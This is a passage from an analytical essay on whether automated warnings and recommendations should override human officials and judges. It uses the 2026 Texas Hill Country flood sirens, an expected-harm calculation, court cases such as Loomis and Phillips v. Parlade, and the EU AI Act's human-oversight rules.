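Two sets of sirens sounded on 16 July 2026. One was a group of six private sirens near campsites in Ingram, which went off at about 3:30 a.m. when rising water triggered their sensors, according to CBS News' *Did the newly installed flood sirens in the Texas Hill Country work?* River Sentry, which installed the sirens, had put the sensors between the river and the places where people slept. The flood damaged three of the sirens. This was system precedence because no official had to approve the alarm, but a device that reacts to water at a certain height doesn't need AI.

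The public sirens are harder to classify. The Kerr County Lead's *Officials* (2026) reports that the county sent 59 phone alerts from 1:36 a.m., then activated three of its six sirens "based on rising water levels". (The Associated Press counted only four county wireless alerts, probably because it left out CodeRED messages.) KSAT (2026) reports that Tara Bushnoe, who manages the Upper Guadalupe River Authority (UGRA), said the county's protocol governed the activation and the other three sites had only minor flooding. Neither the Lead nor KSAT says whether a person or a program activated the sirens.

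A person probably set off the sirens. UGRA's *Flood Warning System Frequently Asked Questions*, which predates the flood, lists Weather Service warnings, river levels or rainfall, and manual action as possible triggers. It also says that authorized staff can control the sirens from their phones, and that river data will help them make the right decision. Shorey Harmon, Thomas's successor, had planned to make the decision himself. Relying on a person worried Stuart Gross, a code enforcement officer in Ingram, who told Texas Public Radio that if somebody "has to push the button, I don't think it's any good".

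Other evidence is ambiguous. In June, Kerr County had not finished its rules on who could trigger a siren. Governor Greg Abbott said one siren failed to sound at first but worked when "triggered again" five or ten minutes later. He could have meant that an official tried again or that a program repeated its command. None of these accounts credits AI. UGRA had scheduled flood-prediction software for a second phase of the project, which was due to continue through the summer of 2027.

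The public sirens can't explain the low death toll either. All six are in the west of the county and can be heard for about a mile, whereas the worst flooding began around Ingram and continued downstream. The storm lasted for days, often in daylight, and residents had watched nearby areas flood for about two days. The Texas Tribune (2026) adds that there were probably fewer visitors because it wasn't a holiday weekend, and that people remembered the previous year. Kelly was awake from about 1:30 a.m. and declared a disaster two hours later.

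Kerrville's mayor, Joe Herring, said that information from RiverHub, UGRA's new river dashboard, had helped crews close bridges and coordinate evacuations and had saved lives "without a doubt". It may have, but a dashboard helps only while someone is looking at it. Mallonee (2026), in *What another Texas flood revealed about the state's warning system*, describes a resident near Comfort who checked RiverHub at midnight, felt reassured and went to bed. By the time a neighbor phoned four hours later to tell him to get out, the river had risen 25 feet at Center Point, four miles upstream.

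### The expected-harm test

The choice between a system and a person can be put as a comparison of expected harm. Consider every occasion on which the system recommends action. Let *s* be the share of those cases it would get wrong if it acted alone, *a* the share that a person with its advice gets wrong, *H* the harm each error causes, and *W* the average harm from waiting for the person. The system should act by itself if

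*s* × *H* < *a* × *H* + *W*, which is the same as *W* > (*s* − *a*) × *H*.

Suppose the system alone is wrong in 4% of cases, an official advised by it is wrong in 2%, and each error does $10 million of harm. Errors then cost an average of $400,000 per case with the system alone and $200,000 with the official. The system should therefore prevail only if waiting for the official costs more than the $200,000 difference.

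How long it takes to lose $200,000 depends on the flood. If a warning is worth $10 million at the start and loses its value evenly over three hours, that loss takes less than four minutes. If the danger builds over three days, it takes about an hour and a half. The same official with the same software might therefore deserve the final say in a flood like that of 2026 but not in one like that of 2025.

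Her 2% error rate assumes that she answers. Suppose she can't be reached one time in ten, and the default is to do nothing when she doesn't respond. Since 96% of the system's recommendations are right, doing nothing is usually a mistake, and her overall error rate becomes 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 96%, or 11.4%. The system's error rate is only 4%, so it now does better even if waiting does no harm. In this example, it does better whenever she is unreachable more than about 2% of the time. The risk that she can't be reached is the strongest argument Kerr County offers for giving the system precedence.

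The two kinds of error also rarely do equal harm. If a needless siren costs $50,000 in lost sleep and minor accidents, a system that is wrong 4% of the time costs an average of $2,000 per recommendation. If a missed warning does $10 million of harm, an official who wrongly blocks one warning in every 200 recommendations costs an average of $50,000 per recommendation. For a siren, giving the system precedence can therefore pass the test even when the official is alert and careful.

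This comparison leaves out floods for which the system recommends nothing. Their outcomes would be the same under either arrangement if people watched the river equally closely, but officials who know that the siren works by itself may stop watching. An agency should count any resulting omission errors against the system.

### Whether better average accuracy is enough

A person should defer to a system that is more accurate on average if she knows nothing the system doesn't and can't tell its good advice from its bad, because overruling it can only make her less accurate. Most officials know at least something the system doesn't, so whether they should defer also depends on how well they use that knowledge.

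Razor Dobbs, a volunteer firefighter in Center Point, was already watching for trouble in July 2026 because the ground was saturated and less rain than usual would cause a flood. A system that used only river gauges would not have had that information. Someone who favors deferring to the system can reply that an agency should add soil moisture to the model, and that people often misuse what they know, as most of the bail judges who overruled their city's risk tool did. But about one in ten judges did better than the tool, so an agency has reason to check each official's record of overrides before taking away the power to override.

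Average accuracy can also hide poor performance in unusual cases. Commissioner Tom Jones said the 2025 flood had stripped vegetation from the banks of the Guadalupe, which let water move faster downstream in 2026. A model fitted to earlier floods might have predicted a later arrival. Suppose a system is right in 99% of ordinary cases but only 39% of unusual ones. If unusual cases make up 5% of the total, the system is right 96% of the time overall. An official who is right 90% of the time in both kinds of case is less accurate on average, yet she should overrule the system in the unusual ones.

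The usual objection, that people see too many cases as exceptions, is fair, but the official has some room for error. If she decided for herself in 20% of cases, including all the unusual ones, the combined accuracy would be 97.2%, better than the system alone. She would lose this advantage only if she treated about a third of all cases as unusual. An official who missed most of the real exceptions would lose it much sooner.

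A different problem arises when many places use the same system. Texas now requires flood sirens in designated areas across 30 counties. Suppose all 30 bought the same software, and it failed everywhere at once in one storm out of 25. Storms that hit every county would see an average of 1.2 failures each, the same as with 30 officials who each failed independently 4% of the time. But when the software failed, it would fail in all 30 counties together, and no county could lend its neighbors a working warning system.

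Officials may also fail together, since they hear the same mild forecast and go away on the same holiday weekend. A vendor can correct a shared fault everywhere at once, which is faster than retraining 30 officials. An agency should still run the expected-harm test for the whole region as well as for one county, because 30 simultaneous failures may do far more than 30 times the harm of one.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody may know the system's accuracy. The system would have to handle 74 comparable floods in a row without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 4%, which would take more than seven centuries in a county with one serious flood a decade. Officials have no better record, so this ignorance isn't in itself a reason to prefer their judgment, but it is a reason to prefer simple triggers over complicated ones. An engineer can test on any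 dry day whether a sensor responds when water reaches it, but needs floods to test whether a model can predict them three hours ahead.

An agency can't decide whether a prompt should prevail over a person from the system's average accuracy alone. It also needs to know how well the system performs in the kind of case at hand, how many places rely on systems with the same faults, and how much harm a few minutes' delay would do.

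### Authority, reasons and the right to contest

The expected-harm test leaves out who has the right to decide. KSAT (2025) reported that county judges and mayors could join a call about the forecast the day before the 2025 flood, and that Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick later said it was up to them "under the law" to evacuate. Voters can remove those officials, but a program that orders people out of their homes has no mandate from voters, even if it makes fewer mistakes.

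An official can exercise authority in advance. A county judge could sign a protocol that sounds a siren whenever the river at Hunt passes a certain height. The decision would still be hers, made with more time and advice than she would have at 3 a.m. But her approval covers only the conditions she considered, and someone has to be responsible for the protocol. KERA News' *One year after Hill Country floods* (2026) reports that when a resident at a June 2026 meeting asked who was in charge of the big picture, Bushnoe answered "right now it's UGRA and Kerr County". Whether an official can approve a binding evacuation order in this way depends on local law.

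People who must obey an order also deserve reasons they can understand and check, such as "The river at Hunt has passed 20 feet." A system's score above 0.7 is such a reason only if someone can explain what went into the score and why 0.7 justifies the order. A more accurate system might give worse reasons than a crude one, and the test would not account for this.

The right to contest an order also matters. A siren doesn't bind anyone, so there is no need to appeal against it. A family can contest an evacuation order only after the danger has passed, but by then they can usually go home. If a court bars a man from his house, he needs a hearing before someone who can change the order. Hearings also let people expose mistakes, as the state's lawyers did with the invented plaintiffs in Mississippi. Abolishing hearings could therefore raise the error rate, which was supposed to be low enough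 to justify giving the automated prompt precedence.

An economist might add all this to *H* as further harm. That works reasonably well for the inconvenience of a needless evacuation, but less well for detention or exclusion from a home, because many people think a court owes a person a hearing even if skipping it would prevent more harm to others. If they are right, these rights limit when anyone may use the test at all, and even software that never made errors would lack the authority to jail someone, though this disagreement matters much less for warning sirens than for court decisions.

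### Arrangements between advice and precedence

An agency can choose a middle course between a prompt that stays open until an official answers it and a system that acts whatever its officials decide. The table shows how four such arrangements would apply to a siren, an evacuation order and a court order.

| Arrangement | Siren | Evacuation order | Court order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic warning, human order | A good fit | People start moving while an official decides | Software wakes a judge but decides nothing |
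| Action after a countdown | A good fit if the countdown is short | Only for conditions an official approved in advance, where the law allows it | Unsuitable |
| Temporary reversible measure | Already temporary | Close low roads until an official reviews the danger | A judge can issue a short order |
| Duty to explain refusal | Explain afterwards | Log a brief reason for accepting or refusing | Give reasons for granting or refusing |

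Texas communities can already activate flood sirens manually, semi-automatically or fully automatically, although local officials typically do it, according to the Texas Water Development Board's *Flash Flood Warning Siren Guide* (2026). The city of San Marcos has sirens that National Weather Service alerts can set off directly. Three alerts each triggered them on the night of 26 May 2025, according to the San Marcos Daily Record. Community Impact (2025) reports that some residents didn't know what the sound meant, and the city acknowledged that the sirens had alarmed people who assumed they meant a tornado.

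Michigan Public (2025) describes advice to install gauges throughout an area so that a siren sounds only when dangerous flooding is under way. This can reduce false alarms, but a siren triggered by rising water gives less notice than one triggered by a forecast. People may also hear the siren and stay. In Comfort, the volunteer fire department sounded its sirens twice in July 2026, about an hour apart, because some residents were lingering. An official still has to decide whether to issue an order and send someone to knock on doors.

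A countdown covers the case where the official is asleep, but it can't distinguish that from the official being on the phone with a trapped family, so the software should try other people before it acts. TWDB requires a primary and a backup administrator for each siren system and calls for a third person as further backup. If each were unreachable 10% of the time, and their absences were unrelated, all three would be unreachable 0.1% of the time, far below the 2% at which the system began to outperform the official in the earlier example.

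Absences are often related, though. Texas Public Radio reports that the three main county officials responsible for emergencies were all out of town or asleep when the water rose in 2025. A countdown is therefore worth having for a siren even where there are backups. The case is weaker for an evacuation order, which binds people and may send them onto flooded roads that the system hasn't detected. An automatic message urging people to move uphill would give them most of the same extra time.

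Temporary measures make it safer to let an automated prompt prevail over a person, but only if somebody can undo them. Software might lower a barrier at a low river crossing and raise it once an official confirms that the road is safe. If the barrier traps a family on the wrong side, they can't recover the ten minutes they lose, so the crossing needs another way out or a person who can open the barrier quickly. The measure should also lapse unless someone renews it, so that a temporary closure doesn't become permanent because nobody reviewed it.

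Requiring officials to explain why they refused advice doesn't help when the official is asleep. Writing out reasons would use up the minutes a siren is meant to save, so an official deciding whether to sound one should act first and explain later. An official deciding on an evacuation could choose from a few short reasons, such as "road flooded" or "gauge faulty", as long as she also had to give a reason for accepting the advice.

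An explanation matters more in court because the person affected can respond to it. If the duty judge refused a recommended protection order at 2 a.m. and recorded that the woman's statement described no immediate threat, the woman would know what to add if she applied again. If the judge granted the order, the former husband would need the judge's reasons just as much. He would get none if the software signed the order when a countdown ended while the judge slept. It would be better for the software to call a second judge.

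## Who is responsible for the order

Suppose the duty judge signs the recommended protection order, but the police records on her screen turn out to belong to another man with the same name. The former husband spends a week out of his house and loses his job. "Who is responsible?" could mean four things: whether the order is valid, who pays for the harm, whether anyone can discipline the judge, and who is morally to blame. These questions can have different answers. A court may cancel the order while the judge owes him nothing, and the person most at fault may be a manager who bought software that matched records by name alone.

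### Whether the order stands

A court order usually binds people until a court cancels it, even if software wrote every word. The former husband has to stay away from the house and ask for a hearing.

Courts that discover AI errors have mostly looked at what an order contains rather than at how it was written. In Georgia, Hannah Payne was serving life plus 13 years for murder and false imprisonment when she asked for a new trial. A prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, drafted an order denying the request. The draft included citations an AI tool had invented, and the trial judge adopted much of it. Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2026) reports that Georgia's Supreme Court vacated the order on 5 May 2026 and told the judge to issue a new one without fictitious citations. Payne's conviction remained in place.

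An order is harder to challenge when software influenced it but it contains no false statements. The duty judge could have followed the software's recommendation without thinking and still signed an order that the woman's sworn statement justified. An appeals court normally reads the judge's reasons and the evidence, which might not show how much the recommendation influenced the judge.

### State v. Loomis

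Wisconsin's highest court faced that problem in a sentencing case. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, which rated him high on all three scales. The report also warned that courts should not use the scores to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether to lock someone up.

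According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the sentencing judge told Loomis that the risk tool COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk tools. The sentences totaled six years in prison and five years under supervision.

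Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process. The company kept its method secret, so he couldn't check the score's accuracy. He also said he had a right to an individual sentence and that COMPAS wrongly took gender into account. An expert witness testified that the judge did not know whether the tool had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

The court upheld the sentence but restricted how judges may use such scores. Judges can't use a score to justify a longer or shorter sentence, or as the deciding factor in judging whether someone can live safely under supervision. Reports that include a score must also carry warnings. *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*, from Today's General Counsel, lists warnings about the tool's secrecy, its lack of validation in Wisconsin, and studies questioning whether it disproportionately rates Black offenders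 as high risk.

The sentence stood because the judge later explained that he had used COMPAS only to corroborate his findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it. Nobody, perhaps including the judge, can test that claim. A judge's memory of his own reasoning may be no more reliable than the memories of the pilots in the flight simulators, who sincerely "remembered" warning signs that had never appeared.

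If the score only corroborated a sentence it could never have changed, the judge did not need it. A defender of the ruling might answer that a low score would have made the judge reconsider, which is a sensible use of a second opinion. But then the score could have affected the sentence, and Loomis had a strong interest in testing it.

In a separate opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result but would require trial judges to set out on the record "a meaningful process of reasoning" about the tool, COMPAS. She added that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

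### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's Court of Justice looked instead at what users of a score do in practice. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for some contracts, decisions that a law authorizes with safeguards, and explicit consent.

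SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused the applicant, OQ, a loan after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA. The agency told OQ the score and described its method in general terms, but it treated how it weighted the factors as a trade secret. It also argued that lenders made the decisions independently and that it made none itself.

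The court rejected this argument, the National Law Review explains, and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the finding that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The judges worried that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the agency that could explain it would deny having made a decision.

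The ruling did not ban credit scores. The case went back to a court in Wiesbaden to consider whether German law provided a valid exception, according to the law firm Michalsons. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that on the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner drew a comparison with AI systems that prepare decisions for people. If that comparison holds, an agency can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee sign whatever the software proposes.

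It is less clear how the reasoning would apply to judges. The GDPR covers much of the work of civil courts, but a separate directive with a similar rule covers police and criminal courts. Reliance would also be harder to prove. Spanish police kept VioGén's risk level in almost all cases too, but the Dane County bail trial showed that frequent agreement isn't proof of reliance. Unlike a lender who has only a score to go on, a judge with a police file might have reached the same answer without it.

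Article 22 probably doesn't cover most evacuation prompts, because they are based on river levels and maps and apply to whole streets. It could, however, cover a tool that used residents' health records to decide whom to move first.

### Phillips v. Parlade

Canceling an order does not compensate anyone it harmed. In the United States, judicial immunity bars almost all damages suits against judges over their judicial acts. T. Matthew Phillips tried to avoid that bar by arguing that a judge who lets AI decide has not acted as a judge.

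Phillips is a California lawyer who represented himself in a Nevada family case. Judge Mari Parlade denied five of his motions in one order, calling them frivolous because they lacked a required heading. Yona recounts in *No Can Sue* that Phillips said the heading was there, but not in capital letters. He concluded that software had searched for the capitalized phrase and that the judge had never checked. The missed heading is weak evidence for this, since a person skimming for a heading in capitals could make the same mistake.

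He sued in federal court, alleging that Parlade had "relied wholly on artificial intelligence" without "any discretionary human thought". On 12 August 2026 Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the case for good. Berman, in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies*, quotes the four factors Navarro considered: whether the act is a normal judicial function, whether it happened in the judge's chambers, whether the dispute centered on a case before the judge, and whether it arose from dealings with the judge in an official capacity. Ruling on a motion in a pending case easily meets this test, which does not consider how the judge reached the ruling.

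Navarro held only that the allegation that Parlade used AI, even if true, would not remove immunity. She did not find that Parlade had used it, or hold that a judge may lawfully hand a decision to a machine. Berman adds that no fact in the decision supports the claim that Parlade relied on AI. Phillips was also a poor candidate to change the law. A magistrate judge had noted in the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025) that this was at least his tenth federal case about alleged misconduct connected with state courts, and that he had won none of them. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but even a plaintiff who could prove that a judge used AI would probably lose because of immunity.

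Judicial immunity has protected worse conduct than careless use of software. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that an Indiana judge was immune for approving, without a hearing and without the girl's knowledge, a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilized. In *Edwards v. Coury*, a later case applying *Stump*, a federal court noted that immunity extends even to allegations of bribery.

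Nine days after the Nevada decision, however, a federal appeals court refused immunity to a Michigan judge in *Till v. King*, finding it plausible that he had engaged in nonjudicial acts, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026). According to the Institute for Justice, a student visiting his court fell asleep while he was giving career advice, and he had her locked up for several hours and put her through a fake trial. Immunity apparently still protects a judge who fails to think about a real trial.

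Immunity from lawsuits makes a judge freer to reject the software's advice, though it looks unfair to the person harmed. If she could be sued, she might follow every recommendation because doing so would make a lawsuit easier to defend.

### Emergency officials and software companies

Emergency officials in the United States have weaker protection from personal liability than judges. If a resident sues a county judge or emergency manager for violating federal rights, the official normally has qualified immunity, which doesn't apply if the official violated a clearly established right that a reasonable person would have known about. But few failed evacuations lead to such a claim, because the Constitution doesn't generally require officials to protect people from natural disasters.

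Claims for ordinary negligence face other obstacles. The Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims over "discretionary" functions, meaning choices that involve policy judgment, and many states have similar rules. The Texas Tort Claims Act excludes claims over an employee's reaction to an emergency if the employee followed the applicable law or, where no law applied, did not act with conscious indifference or reckless disregard for safety. The Texas act also allows only certain kinds of claim, such as those involving vehicles or the use of tangible property. The Texas Supreme Court has held that information is not tangible property, so a suit over a misread prompt might fail even if the emergency exclusion did not apply.

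These rules give agencies a reason to avoid binding instructions. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the discretionary exclusion does not apply when an employee disregards a specific, mandatory policy. If a federal agency had a binding rule to close a campground whenever the river passed 20 feet, it would have more trouble defending an employee who ignored the reading than one who had weighed an optional recommendation. A lawyer might therefore advise an agency to call every prompt "advisory", even when clear triggers would save more lives.

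The company that made the software may be a better target for a lawsuit. In July 2026 a judge in New York dismissed an attorney's suit against court officials who had referred her for discipline over AI errors in a brief, because judicial immunity protected them. The judge did not decide her product-liability claims against OpenAI, according to Mealey's *OpenAI, Court Officials Escape Claims Over Attorney's AI-Disciplinary Referral* (2026). In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product if a company puts it on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective flood model would not have to prove that the vendor was careless, but would still have to prove that the model was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Courts can ease that burden in technically complex cases. A model that missed one flood isn't necessarily defective, since even a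 good model misses some.

### Appeals and discipline

In Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh points out that Phillips could still appeal in the state courts or complain to the body that disciplines judges. An appeal can correct the ruling, while a complaint concerns the judge's conduct and may not change the ruling.

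Such a complaint may be difficult to prove. The Arizona Commission on Judicial Conduct's *Disposition of Complaint 25-267* (2025) concerned, among other things, an allegation that a judge had not personally drafted the final order in a family case. The commission can act only on clear and convincing evidence, and a litigant rarely sees how an order was written. Delegating the drafting also isn't misconduct in itself, since most judges with law clerks do it.

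A New York bill introduced by State Senator Michelle Hinchey in November 2026 would make one kind of error easier to punish by treating "fabricated legal authority" in a judge's order as misconduct. Judges could still use AI. Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026) reports that the state's conduct commission would decide how culpable the judge was, whether the fabrications affected the outcome and what sanction to impose. Berg (2026), in *NY Bill Takes Aim At Judges' Use Of Fake AI Legal Authority*, describes a possible referral for impeachment.

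The definition covers statutes and cases that don't exist. It apparently doesn't cover invented witnesses, like those in the Mississippi order, or a judge's unthinking reliance on a bad risk score. Fake citations are an attractive target for legislation because they are easy to prove, but other machine output that a judge accepts may do more harm.

So far the people who draft orders have often fared worse than those who sign them. The Georgia Supreme Court barred Leslie, a prosecutor, from practicing before it for six months, according to ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use*. A California appeals court fined a lawyer $5,000 for citing fabricated cases in a dispute over a dog. The commissioner who approved an order containing fake citations has since become a judge, as Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake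 AI case citations* (2026) notes. This may be just, because a lawyer who invents a citation or fails to check one has misled the court, but a judge who signs an order is supposed to have checked its citations too.

Emergency managers answer to employers and voters, and in some countries to prosecutors. An Italian court gave Bernardo De Bernardinis, a civil protection official, a two-year suspended sentence for wrongly reassuring residents of L'Aquila before the 2009 earthquake. Appeal judges acquitted the six scientists who had been convicted alongside him.

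### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Lawsuits and discipline come after harm, but the EU's 2024 AI Act sets duties in advance for companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems and organizations that use them. The high-risk systems listed in Annex III include those that classify emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or ambulances, set priorities for dispatch, or triage emergency patients. The list also includes systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts.

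The Copenhagen cardiac-arrest alerts would probably fall under the first group. A program that only recommends clearing a valley may not, because an evacuation order isn't a dispatch of emergency services, although such an order can affect far more people than one ambulance call. VioGén is closer to the entry on police systems that assess a person's risk of becoming a crime victim, provided its scoring method meets the Act's definition of AI. A chatbot sold for general use isn't on the list, but a court that adopted one to apply the law to cases could itself take on a provider's duties. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks and don't materially influence a decision, unless they profile people.

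Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the things listed in the left-hand column below. The examples are invented.

| What Article 14 requires the overseer to be able to do | In a dispatch center |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice malfunctions | Know that it often misses callers who whisper |
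| Remain aware of automation bias | Keep checking after a month of correct alerts |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether "80" is a probability or a rank |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Send an ambulance to a call that the system ranked low |
| Stop the system safely | Return to handling calls by hand |

Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them.

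The law is unusual in naming a psychological bias, but being aware of the bias may not help much. The students in the 1999 flight experiment knew that their aid could make mistakes and still followed most of its wrong prompts. The duty to make an override possible is easier to verify because an inspector can look for the button, but finding one doesn't establish that anyone has the time or confidence to press it.

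None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but amendments that entered into force in July moved the date to 2 December 2027. For systems that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products, such as some medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports both dates.

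### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when a complex system fails, investigators and the public tend to blame the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over it. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver, whereas the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a control room light suggested it had closed, because the light showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators misjudged the situation and reduced the emergency cooling, and early accounts blamed them. She also discusses the Air France jet that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its speed sensors iced over and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots mishandled the aircraft, but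 they had to take over suddenly, with confusing instruments and little practice at flying by hand at that altitude.

Two famous accidents can't show how common this is. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) provides some experimental support. Participants judged hypothetical crashes in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. When both had made an error, participants blamed the human more than the machine.

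The nearest person may also deserve some of the blame. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. Federal investigators named her inattention as the probable cause but also criticized Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge the company. Elish's argument explains much of that difference, but it doesn't make Vasquez blameless, since watching the road was her job and she could have done it.

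In court, the judge's name is on the order, but immunity protects her, and the blame may shift to a clerk, an intern or a lawyer. People seem to blame whoever is both close to the error and easy to punish, and that person's role may differ between a cockpit and a courthouse.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring human oversight often protects bad software rather than guarding against it. He examined 41 policies, some of which restricted fully automated decisions, while others stressed human discretion or demanded "meaningful" human involvement. Research suggests that people generally can't perform the oversight these policies expect of them. Green argues that the policies therefore make it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools, because officials can answer any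 criticism by saying that a human makes the final decision.

*Loomis* fits the argument well. The court knew that COMPAS was secret and that nobody had validated it in Wisconsin, but it let judges keep seeing the scores because they would receive warnings and use their own judgment.

Green would put the burden on institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the task at all and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the plan before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

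People sometimes improve on the software, as a minority of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues did. Green could argue that this result supports his demand for evidence, since an agency can't tell whether its own overseers improve on the software without measuring.

A human can also be useful for reasons other than accuracy. The former husband can explain to a judge that the police have the wrong man, and she can change the order. That is a good reason to keep a human judge involved, but it doesn't help him if she assumes that what the screen shows is right.

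A practical objection to Green's standard is that evidence about rare disasters may never be available. A county can test whether officials notice simulated errors, but it can't observe them in fifty real floods. If the standard required proof from real emergencies, it would block good tools along with bad ones, so simulations and trials in related work would have to be enough. Green's criticism also applies less fully to the AI Act than to many of the policies he studied, because the Act has separate requirements for risk management, data quality and accuracy. The weakness he describes would return if regulators accepted a human reviewer as a substitute for meeting those requirements.

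### Conditions for fair blame

Philosophers have long held that people deserve blame only for what they knew, or should have known, and could control. Whether someone deserves blame for acting on automated advice therefore depends on what they knew, how much time they had, and whether they could refuse without being punished.

To be responsible for the order, the official needs to know what the advice means and when it tends to be wrong, or have a reasonable way to find out. The Lion Air pilots lacked this knowledge because Boeing had left MCAS, a flight-control system, out of their manuals. Ignorance is a weaker excuse for someone who skipped the training or never opened the file.

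Suppose an agency sends a reviewer 240 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, and checking one properly takes ten minutes. She can properly check only 48. If she misses a serious error in the other 192, whoever set her workload is mainly at fault, unless she ignored obvious warning signs.

An officer using VioGén could raise a woman's risk level but had no power to lower it. So it may be fair to blame the officer for leaving a rating too low, but not for the restrictions that follow from a rating that is too high.

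An official is less to blame for following the software's bad advice if her supervisor reprimands her for every override. But a penalty doesn't excuse everything. If she is nearly certain that the software is sending families toward a flooded road, she should override it and accept the reprimand.

Someone who doesn't meet the conditions for blame during an emergency may have met them earlier. Kerr County's officials could not respond to a flood while they were asleep, but they could have arranged beforehand for someone else to be awake. The same applies to the people who chose a threshold, bought the software or decided what the screen would show. They often had months to think without being rushed, so they may meet the conditions more fully than the official who pressed the button.

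Finding fault with the vendor doesn't automatically reduce the official's share of the blame, because blame isn't a fixed amount. An official's responsibility also involves more than blame. When Randal Collins accepted responsibility for the decisions made on the night of the Oʻahu flood, he took on a duty to explain them and to fix what had gone wrong. An emergency manager has that duty even when it would be unfair to blame her for the mistake.

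## Design rules that keep the decision-maker accountable

Whether an official deserves blame for a bad order depends partly on what she knew and whether she could refuse, and the people who design her screen and procedures affect both. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites four requirements for effective oversight. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognize when she should, control of her own attention, and a real intention to do the job.

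Most safeguards take time. Suppose again that a flood warning is worth $10 million at first and loses its value evenly over three hours. A 30-second step then costs about $28,000. If a serious error does $10 million of harm, the step is worthwhile only if it prevents at least one error in every 360 recommendations. If the danger builds more slowly and the warning loses its value over three days, preventing one error in about 8,600 recommendations is enough.

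### Before the emergency

Work that an agency finishes beforehand costs almost nothing on the night.

| Rule | Failure it addresses | How it works | Time cost on the night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the thresholds | A hidden policy judgment, or no agreed trigger | The agency publishes each trigger, the costs behind it and who approved it | None |
| Name the decision-maker and a deputy | The prompt reaches someone who is asleep or can't issue the order | A rota names both and says when the deputy takes over | The wait before the deputy takes over |
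| Set the no-response default | A software setting determines what happens if nobody answers | The agency chooses a default for each kind of order | None |
| Rehearse without the system | Staff lose their skills, or the system goes down | Staff run some exercises from raw readings, by phone and on paper | None |

All four rules rest on reasoning and on cases such as Kerr County. There seem to be no experiments comparing agencies that follow them with agencies that don't.

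Publishing a threshold lets residents object while there is still time to change it, though an agency's lawyers may not want the threshold to be binding. A fixed threshold can also be wrong for an unusual storm, so the official should be free to depart from it if she records why.

An agency can test its rota by phoning the people on it at 3 a.m. without warning. The default when nobody answers should depend on which mistake would do more harm. For example, a siren should usually sound, but a court order should not take effect just because the judge did not answer.

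Some clinicians detected fewer tumors on their own after months of working with AI, which partly supports having emergency managers rehearse without the system. Nobody knows how much practice would prevent a similar decline in emergency managers.

### Recording a first judgment

Cognitive forcing means adding steps that make users think before they accept advice. The best-known step is to ask for the user's own answer before showing the system's. It is meant to prevent commission errors by people who never form their own view.

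*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that, in early studies of one-off decisions, withholding information or making people commit to an answer first reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) notes that people often found the most effective steps frustrating.

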